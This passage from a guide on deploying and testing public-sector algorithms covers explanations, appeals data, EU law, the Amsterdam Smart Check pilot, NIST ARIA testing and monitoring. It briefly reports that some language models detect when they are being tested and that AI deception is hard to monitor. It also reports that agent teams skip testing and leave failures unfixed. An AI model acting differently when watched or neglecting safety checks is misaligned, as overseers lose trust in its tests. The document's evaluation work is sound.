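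Researchers often test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do in a new case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants in total estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The researchers varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see its formula.

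People who saw a simple formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output. But they did not make better use of its advice, and people who could see inside a model were worse at correcting it when it badly mispriced an unusual flat. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. Estimating the price of someone else's flat is very different from reading a letter about your own rent, and a claimant has more reason to look for errors. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high score for understanding as proof that people will spot mistakes.

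### Checking that people can use it

Staff use explanations to decide when to overrule a system. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help with that decision. They gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians also saw predictions, some from a standard model and others from one deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians were also shown explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. The table shows the change from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%.

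| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up 2.9 percentage points | Up 4.4 points |
| Biased | Down 11.3 points | Down 9.1 points |

Explanations seemed to reduce the damage from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore gives no good evidence that explanations protected patients from a bad model, even when the highlighted areas had little to do with the diagnosis. The clinicians worked on written cases with one kind of explanation, so other explanations might do better on a ward. A deployer that relies on staff to catch errors should run a similar test that includes outputs it knows are wrong.

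Claimants have to be able to act on an explanation as well as understand it, and a test of understanding alone can miss problems with the appeal process. Suppose the office takes past refusals that it now knows were wrong and gives the letters and payslips to 40 volunteers. If 31 find the mistake but only 12 manage to submit an appeal, the letter works reasonably well but the appeal process does not.

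Even a true and clear explanation can lead someone to do the wrong thing. Suppose a woman earns £900 a month, but the software counts one payslip twice and records £1,800. If the office tells her only that she would have qualified with an income below £1,500, she may turn down extra shifts instead of sending in her payslip again. The office's letter should therefore give the income it recorded and the source of that figure, as well as the limit. An explanation is also useless if it names something nobody can change or dispute, or if it arrives after the appeal deadline.

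More fundamentally, describing how a model reached a result does not establish that the result was right. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, mentions work by three researchers in Germany which concludes that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. In the duplicated payslip example, a tool could correctly report that income caused the refusal, but somebody would still have to check the income figure against the facts.

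### Keeping data on recourse

Recourse is a way for an affected person to contest a decision and have it changed. To find out whether it works, the office should keep a record of every contest, including those that people abandon. Each record should include the dates of the decision, the contest and the final answer, as well as the result, the reason for any reversal, and who made the final decision. The office should be able to break these records down by group, under the same privacy rules as its other fairness data.

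The reason for a reversal matters because reversals can have several causes. The software may have misread a payslip, a caseworker may have applied the wrong rule, or the claimant may have sent in a new document. Only the first is a software error, although all three claimants should have got their money. Contests can also give early warning of a new fault.

Suppose that over two years the office uses the software's figures to refuse 10,000 claims. Claimants appeal against 200 of these refusals, and the office reverses 120. The reversal rate is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 120 of the 10,000 refusals, or 1.2%, were wrong.

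Neither figure is the error rate for the 9,800 people who did not appeal. Those who appealed may have had the strongest cases, in which case 60% is far too high for everyone else. But some people with equally strong cases may have been too ill, busy or frightened to appeal. The appeals data are consistent with an overall error rate anywhere from 1.2%, if everyone who did not appeal was correctly refused, to 99.2%, if they were all wrongly refused.

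The office can narrow this range by re-examining refusals that nobody contested. If caseworkers check 300 of them at random and find 15 wrong, the estimated error rate among uncontested refusals is 5%, with a 95% interval from 3.1% to 8.1%. That suggests about 490 wrong refusals among the 9,800. Adding the 120 reversals would bring the total to about 610, or 6.1% of all refusals, and the appeals process would have corrected only about a fifth of these errors.

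Breaking the figures down by group can show who does not get that far. The next table splits the same refusals by whether the office's letters are in the claimant's first language.

| | Letters in first language | Letters in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals | 180 (2.25% of refusals) | 20 (1.0%) |
| Reversals | 104 (58% of appeals) | 16 (80%) |
| Reversals as a share of refusals | 1.3% | 0.8% |

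The claimants in the second group appealed less than half as often, a difference too large to put down to chance, so the last row is not good evidence that the office made fewer mistakes with them. They also won a larger share of their appeals, although with only 20 appeals this could be luck. Perhaps they appealed only against the most obvious mistakes. A random check of uncontested refusals in each group would help to show whether the error rates differ, and the office should meanwhile translate its letters.

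Low appeal rates and high reversal rates can occur together. In 2023, the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage, a form of US public health insurance mainly for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Only 11.7% of the refusals were appealed, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, according to the health policy organisation KFF in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025). Insurers changed about 9.6% of all refusals. These figures cover decisions made with and without software, and an appeal may include new medical evidence, so they do not measure the error rate of any algorithm.

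The time a contest takes matters as well as whether it succeeds. The office set a 30-day limit on the median time to a final answer, but half of all contests can take longer than the median. It should also report how long the slowest tenth take, because a claimant who wins after six months may already have lost her home. The office should be equally careful in interpreting a fall in the number of appeals, which could mean fewer mistakes or a new online form that people can't complete.

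### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. If an organisation makes such decisions under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the result. They can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) discusses the €825 million fine that Uber received for breaking the rules on automated decisions.

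Lawyers had long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in February 2025 that it does. People have a right to learn the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The court reasoned that people cannot fully use their right to contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

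The case had reached the court because of a dispute over what the firm had to disclose. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to hand over the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check the firm's answer.

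The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining it. For a credit profile, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court of Justice did not require that format or say it would always be enough. It also required the firm to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent the customer.

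Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that an organisation must give any information it considers secret to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country cannot make a blanket rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure. A deployer should therefore prepare a plain explanation for the affected person and a fuller technical record for a judge, and make sure its contract entitles it to get both from the provider.

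National courts are still working out the details. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) describes the background to four German cases about people who had asked SCHUFA, a credit bureau, to explain their scores. In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and ruled that the bureau must explain how it weighs each type of data (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). An appeal court in Dresden must now rehear the four cases.

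An organisation can't necessarily avoid these duties by having a person approve each result. In an earlier SCHUFA case, from 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The document should record how often staff depart from the software's output, because approval by a caseworker who accepts every figure is weak evidence of human judgement.

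### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when software does not make the decision alone. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to the Act, which include many used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

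The right's starting date is less clear. The Act's general date of application is 2 August 2026, which the European Union's July changes did not move. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the postponed parts listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, so on the wording of the Act the article already applies. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, a date also given in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A deployer could argue that until then no system has the classification that the right depends on. A claimant could reply that lawmakers postponed other provisions by name but not this one.

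The amended Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make such systems comply by 2 August 2030. The benefit office would be unwise to wait for this deadline, even if it applies, because the GDPR may already require an explanation and the office needs the same information to handle appeals.

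BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should also guide the interpretation of Article 86. BEUC, which represents more than 40 consumer organisations, wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise a possible breach and complain to a regulator. It also asks for guidelines that encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request and require them to give reasons if they refuse to explain. These are a campaigning organisation's proposals, not settled law. Still, sending an explanation whenever someone is turned down would help people who do not know they can ask for one.

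### Whether good outcomes matter more

Some philosophers and doctors think that organisations should spend less effort on explanations and more on proving that their systems work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they were justified because they had evidence that it helped. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue that current explanation methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions and that thorough validation protects patients better. In the experiment with the biased diagnostic model, explanations did little to protect accuracy, which supports their argument.

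Their argument is strong where an organisation can measure outcomes well and the person affected has no special knowledge of the answer. A patient can't read her own X-ray and correct the software, so she gains more from a trial showing that the software saves lives than from a highlighted copy of the X-ray.

If the income software is right 91.5% of the time, 170 of every 2,000 benefit claimants have a wrong figure, and they can't tell from the average whether they are among the 170. Many could find out by comparing the figure with their payslips. They may also be legally entitled to the money, however accurate the software is for other people. The office's evidence about outcomes comes partly from people who contest its decisions, so if it withholds reasons, it will also learn less about its mistakes.

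The office therefore needs both, but the balance should depend on the system. For a tool that reads scans, most of the budget should go on measuring what happens to patients, who should also have a way to get a second opinion. For a tool that calculates income, each claimant should receive the figure, its source and a simple way to correct it, even if the software is highly accurate on average.

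## Testing before release, and what the results can support

The entries on fairness, robustness and explanations all depend on tests, but some tests are much closer to real use than others. A model that scores last year's claims well may do worse once caseworkers act on its scores and claimants are waiting for money. For each figure, the deployment document should state what kind of test produced it and include only conclusions that the test can support.

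### Six kinds of test

The table lists the main kinds of test, ordered roughly by how close each is to real use. The example uses the benefit office's claim-scoring model and invented claims.

| Test | What the office does | Main cost | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Runs the model on stored claims with known answers | A few days of staff time | "The model found 70% of the overpayments in 1,000 past claims" |
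| Simulation | Invents claimants and caseworkers and models how they behave | Weeks of work on the assumptions | "If caseworkers work at their usual pace, 9% of payments will be late" |
| Adversarial probing | Pays people to trick the system | Skilled testers | "Twelve tricks worked, and the provider has blocked nine" |
| Silent run | Scores live claims but hides the scores from caseworkers | Extra checks and months of waiting | "This spring, the model's choices contained more overpayments than the caseworkers' choices" |
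| Limited pilot | Lets the scores decide who gets checked, for a few hundred claimants | Possible harm to those claimants | "Caseworkers used the scores as intended, and we found no serious delays" |
| Field trial | Compares many claimants with and without the model | A long study, and more people at risk | "The model reduced wrong payments without increasing rent arrears" |

A fixed dataset gives every version of a model the same test, so versions are easy to compare. But the office knows the right answer only for claims that somebody chose to check, and those claims are not typical. Research papers are a poor guide to this problem, because Hutchinson and colleagues found that researchers normally test models on data from the same source as the training data.

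A simulation can cover situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, but its results depend on assumptions about people. In adversarial probing, also called red teaming, testers try the worst inputs they can devise. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but testers cannot use even 50 to estimate how often ordinary claimants will encounter it. Some language models can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in use.

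A silent run uses real claims without affecting anyone. Suppose the model and the caseworkers each choose 200 of a month's 2,000 claims to check, and 60 claims are on both lists. The office already checks the caseworkers' 200, so it needs 140 extra checks to judge the rest of the model's choices. It can do these after paying the claims, so no claimant has to wait. The office can't learn from a silent run how caseworkers will treat a score, because they never see one.

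A pilot can reveal harms, but it usually involves too few people to rule out rare ones. If none of 300 checked claimants is evicted, the true rate could still be about 1%, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people. For an office that checks 2,400 claimants a year, that would be 24 evictions. Only a field trial with a comparison group, ideally assigned at random, can show that the model changed people's lives.

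### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran several of these tests on a welfare model and then abandoned it. The city's caseworkers review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. In 2019 the city began designing the model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. It wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real errors in a higher share of them. It predicted that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

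Reporters obtained the code and summary results through a records request. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents their analysis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the project's history and comes from a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

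The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It measured fairness by the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table gives results for the original model.

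| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth, which is the conflict that Chouldechova's equation describes.

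The city then did something close to a silent run, applying the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having staff reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias and found that they, in contrast, tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often.

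To correct the model, developers gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had not. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at picking out applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, so that the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot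 Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and later told the council that he would have found such bias very difficult to justify. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

The training data can explain the excess of flags. By the city's labels, more than half of the training cases had needed investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in normal work. Suppose a model catches half of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications need investigating, it makes 250 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. If only 70 do, it makes 35 correct flags and 279 wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could easily have fixed this problem with a higher cut-off, but that the new bias is harder to explain.

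Chance may have contributed to the 22% difference. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 95% interval for that difference would run from 8% lower to 61% higher. Human judgement may also have contributed, because staff decided which flags were wrong, and the city accepted that such labels were open to interpretation.

It is also unclear what the city compared the model with. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which made a direct comparison impossible. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications in parallel. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes enforcement staff checking the applications the model flagged. If that was the only human review, nobody knows which of the 1,600 applicants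 caseworkers would have chosen.

The register entry also shows how documentation can mislead. The city last changed it in September 2025 and marked the model as out of use, but the entry still lists the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff. It gives no pilot results, so a reader could easily conclude that the model had worked well before the city retired it.

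### Two readings of the Amsterdam pilot

The testing arguably worked, because the silent run exposed one bias and the pilot another, and the city stopped after three or four months instead of defending its investment. De Koning wanted another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to a process the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

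On the other reading, the aim was mistaken and better testing could not have fixed that. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, before the first bias results. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Hilde Weerts suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to focus on preventing fraud.

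Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the council's input valuable. The city dropped age and several other variables in response, but went ahead with the experiment that the council wanted to stop. Adding safeguards might not have persuaded benefit recipients either. A study described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI.

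The first reading is right about the model, since the pilot stopped a tool that did not do what the city wanted. But a pilot of fraud detection can't show whether fraud detection was the right project. To answer the council's objection, the city would have had to argue about priorities, and doing that before spending €500,000 would have been cheaper.

### What NIST's ARIA pilot found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran three kinds of test on the same products in the pilot of its ARIA programme, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven chatbots for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around dietary needs, and giving travel advice. The tasks represent more serious risks. Plot secrets, for instance, stand in for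 private or dangerous information.

In model testing, NIST gave the chatbots a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbots break their rules. In field testing, people used them normally and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators judged 508 conversations, and NIST (2025) combined their judgements with the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. The table shows three examples. Each column covers a different chatbot and task, so scores are comparable only within a column.

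| Test | Travel advice | Television series | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The travel and television chatbots looked safer on the fixed prompts than in the other tests, while the meal planner looked much riskier. The television chatbot scored worse in normal use than under deliberate attack. However, each task had only three to eight fixed prompts, and one prompt asked for hot dogs "the more raw, the better", so a few unusual prompts could explain much of the difference.

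In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores. This rule is cautious because a good result in one test can't cancel out a bad result in another. An average would hide the meal planner's poor result.

Testers and annotators also disagreed. For normal use of the travel chatbot, testers' answers gave a risk score of 1.67 and annotators' judgements gave 3.06, perhaps because people asking for directions don't always notice wrong ones. A deployment document that reports only user satisfaction could miss errors that users don't notice.

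The pilot shows that an organisation can combine these tests, but it has not yet shown that the scores predict harm. NIST describes the field tests as taking place in "pseudo-real world conditions". Testers had to imagine that they wanted to plan a trip, so bad advice did not disrupt any real travel. NIST is still working on how to show the uncertainty in its scores. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the findings of a separate red-teaming event in the programme remain unpublished.

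### When the parts pass and the whole fails

Suppose the benefit office feeds figures from its income software into the claim-scoring model, which treats a gap between declared and calculated income as a sign of overpayment. If 600 of 2,000 claims involve unusual incomes and the software miscalculates income for 40% of them, 240 claims will show a false gap. Those claims alone could take up all 200 checks. The scoring model may still have passed its test, because the provider tested it with correct incomes.

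Teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) can fail in a similar way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents could not meet both of their goals, which were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight agents running the same model.

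With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, programs built by teams of agents caught a percentage of sepsis cases 59 points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. When the agents instead built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Testing a single agent, or testing the team on another task, would not have predicted how the team behaved.

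Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice, because it lay outside their own assignment. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. This combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team.

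The researchers treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, but catching more cases meant treating more patients, and a hospital might prefer a different balance. They also tested only Anthropic's models.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people. In one simulation, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. A case succeeds if the patient gets an appointment in time and whoever loses a slot gets a new one. When patients' information arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent handling all callers succeeded in 92.6% of cases, compared with 56.9% when each caller had a separate agent. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 84.6% and 70.2%.

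In 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but nobody booked the patient in time. Extra instructions, including one to book urgent patients for the same day, raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

The number of agents also matters. In another simulation, where agents shared a limited computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. A pilot with four users could therefore miss a problem that appears with sixteen.

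An average can also hide the fact that a failure harms some people more than others. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When one added sentence warned the agents that others might follow the same routing tip, they crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 humans, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the humans' 44. On average, someone who relied on an agent would have arrived much later than someone who chose for themselves.

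These simulations show that a system can fail even when each of its parts is sound, but not how often such failures would happen in a real clinic. They are a good reason to test the assembled system with a realistic number of users and to report results for each group of people it serves.

### How good is good enough, and who decides

Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between a model being good enough and being better than some alternative. For example, a model could be fairer than Amsterdam's caseworkers but still too unfair to use.

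An office can judge a model by several standards. Chen's question suggests comparing the model with current practice, because rejecting an imperfect tool may leave people with something worse. A stricter standard sets a fixed limit on serious harm, whoever causes it. This protects people where current practice is already bad, but it may block an improvement. A third standard compares the model with other uses of the same money. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, recalled discussing whether the city could have hired people to contact residents personally instead. An office should consider such alternatives before building anything. At launch, it should require the model to do at least as well as current practice and also set a fixed limit for the worst harms, such as eviction.

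Choosing a limit means deciding how much risk other people should bear, and NIST does not make that decision. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA is not a certification scheme, and future versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. This allows for local differences, but it also lets an organisation that wants a tool decide what risk is acceptable, unless a regulator sets a minimum. Consulting affected people may not produce an agreed limit, because some, like Amsterdam's Participation Council, may reject the system at any limit.

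Independent assessors can at least check whether a system meets its threshold. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders interview everyone from managers to affected people, and examine both the system's results and how the team built it. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, and interviewed six experts about it. They found the method usable but want larger and longer studies.

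The test against the threshold should also account for the uncertainty in a result. Suppose the office will accept the model only if at least 9% of its checks find overpayments. In a pilot, 66 of 600 checks (11%) find them. The 95% interval runs from 8.7% to 13.8%, so the true rate could be below 9%. If the rate stays at 11% over 1,200 checks, the interval narrows to between 9.3% and 12.9%, and the model passes because the whole interval is above 9%. The extra checks delay 600 more claimants, so the office has to decide how much certainty is worth that delay. For a limit on harm, the upper end of the interval should be below the threshold.

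### Using results from another site

A neighbouring county may want to use the same income software without repeating every test. One view is that each site should test for itself, as Wong and colleagues recommend for the sepsis model. Another is that repeating full tests everywhere wastes money and keeps small sites from using good tools. A compromise is to predict the local result from the existing one and check that prediction with a smaller test.

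In the first county, the software was right on 95% of claims with ordinary incomes and 60% of claims with unusual ones. If half of the second county's claimants have unusual incomes, these results predict an overall accuracy of 77.5% there. The second county could check 200 of its own claims at random. If the software gets 140 right, or 70%, the 95% interval runs from 63% to 76%. The predicted 77.5% is outside that interval, so something other than the mix of incomes probably differs, perhaps the layout of local payslips. The county should find the cause before using the software.

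A result inside the interval would be encouraging but not conclusive, because 200 claims can't rule out a small overall difference or a large difference for a small group. The local test should therefore include extra claims from the people a mistake would hurt most. The test covers only the software. Whether caseworkers notice errors depends on their workload and training, so the second county still needs its own pilot of the whole process.

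The same caution applies within one city. In Amsterdam, a model corrected for bias using earlier applications showed the opposite bias on new ones.

### Testing again after a change

Some would repeat every test after any change. Ezaki's routing experiment supports this, since adding one sentence lengthened the average journey by half. But running a new pilot for every correction would delay urgent fixes, leaving people exposed to known faults. Others would repeat tests only after major changes, which saves money but requires somebody to judge in advance which changes are major. Testing on a fixed timetable avoids that judgement and can catch changes the provider has not announced, but a fault may go unnoticed until the next test.

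The office can match the test to what changed. It should run its fixed dataset after every change, since that takes little effort. It needs another silent run if it introduces a new model, cut-off or data source, or if the group of claimants changes. It needs another pilot if the change affects what caseworkers do with the output, such as letting them pay low-scoring claims without reviewing them. For a team of agents, the office should treat a new model as a new system even if the model does better on its own, because in the sepsis experiment the most capable model had the largest gap between one agent and a team.

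Attempts to fix a fault need the same testing. Amsterdam's reweighting was meant to remove a bias, and it largely did so on the earlier applications. A second silent run on new applications might have exposed the reversed bias before it affected anyone.

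## Monitoring a system in use

Amsterdam discovered its model's reversed bias only because staff kept measuring after the earlier tests had gone well. Monitoring is any repeated measurement of a system once people are using it. The benefit office should write its monitoring plan before launch, in four steps:

1. Decide what to log, so that staff can later link each output to what a caseworker did and what happened to the claimant.
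2. Decide how often to look. This depends on how quickly the harm does damage, how many cases arrive, and how soon the office learns their outcomes.
3. Decide what to compare the results with. The office should always keep the baseline from before launch, because a comparison with last month misses slow changes. If the share of late payments rises by 0.3 percentage points a month, no single month looks alarming, but after a year the share is 3.6 points higher.
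4. Decide what triggers an alarm, and estimate how often it will go off by chance and how long a real problem will last before anyone notices.

### What NIST found

Most of these decisions have no standard procedure. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that regulators in the United States and Europe urge hospitals to monitor prediction models but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. The broadest survey of the problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (March 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

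The workshops took place in April and May 2025. The first two were for 33 experts from federal agencies and 26 from outside government, and the third, for NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. The report mentions about 200 outside experts and more than 250 participants overall, although the three figures add up to only 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

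| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few tools for comparing models; unclear baselines and thresholds; too little ground truth; difficulty in detecting drift; the cost of long-term tracking |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Costs beyond computing; logs scattered across many machines |
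| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research on how people and AI influence each other; little knowledge of who the users are and what they want; neglected usage data; the burden of giving feedback |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Difficulty in detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; complex and changing rules |
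| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs that miss widely spread harm; difficulty in tracing the effects of open-weight models |

Some problems affect every category. Participants lacked trusted standards for methods and tools, and some did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. Deployers often can't see how a model works or what data went into it. Organisations have few good ways to share information about incidents, and little incentive to publish bad news about their own products. Monitoring is also expensive and requires experts who are hard to hire.

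Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected something practitioners worry about. The report records difficulties but does not test any method of monitoring. It covers only an AI system and the components that interact directly with it, so it excludes indicators of society at large, such as economic trends, even though one of its categories concerns large-scale impacts.

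Rao and colleagues also list questions on which the field has no consensus. The table condenses them and adds answers that would suit the benefit office.

| Topic | Open questions | What the benefit office could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What does monitoring add to risk management? How does it relate to auditing? How can its results be more widely useful? | Monitoring shows whether the failures defined before launch are happening, and an auditor later checks the records |
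| Responsibility | Who monitors, and who fixes incidents? How can organisations share the work, reduce the burden on users, and allow continuing tests by outsiders? | The person named for each outcome monitors it, and the contract obliges the provider to fix software faults and allow outside tests |
| Scope | Are existing metrics enough? Should monitoring depend on the risk or the use? When is an AI feature too minor to monitor? | Anything that can delay or reduce a payment needs monitoring |
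| Cadence | How often should monitoring happen? Should time or events decide? How can organisations follow long-term effects as well as incidents? | Weekly for late payments, quarterly for overpayments and rent arrears, and after every change |
| Methods | Which measures from before release still work afterwards? How should organisations combine automated and human checks? | Software counts every case, and people examine a random sample |

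### Logs and privacy

The Barcelona audit could not explain the gap between men and women because nobody had recorded the analysts' searches. But a log detailed enough to explain every decision also records people's lives in detail. Rao and colleagues quote the term "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" for this problem.

| What to log | Why the office needs it | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
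| Software version, settings and date | To link a change in results to a change in the system | Little needed, as these are not personal data |
| Inputs, score and calculated income | To repeat the calculation and answer appeals | Keep names in the claim file and use a code in the monitoring log |
| What the caseworker saw and did | To separate software faults from human ones | Don't use the log to rank individual staff |
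| Outcome, and the date the office learned it | To measure errors and delays | Delete the link to the person after the last planned measurement |
| Group membership | To compare groups | Store it separately and restrict access |
| Text of chatbot conversations | To find wrong advice | Remove names, keep a sample, and delete the rest early |

Logs can identify people even after their names are removed. An entry for a claim at a village office at 9:14 on a Monday may identify the only person who was there. But the office can't delete its logs too soon. It measures rent arrears 60 days after a check, so if it deletes the logs after 30 days, it can't connect the arrears to the software's decisions. The retention period should therefore cover the slowest outcome in the document and the deadline for appeals.

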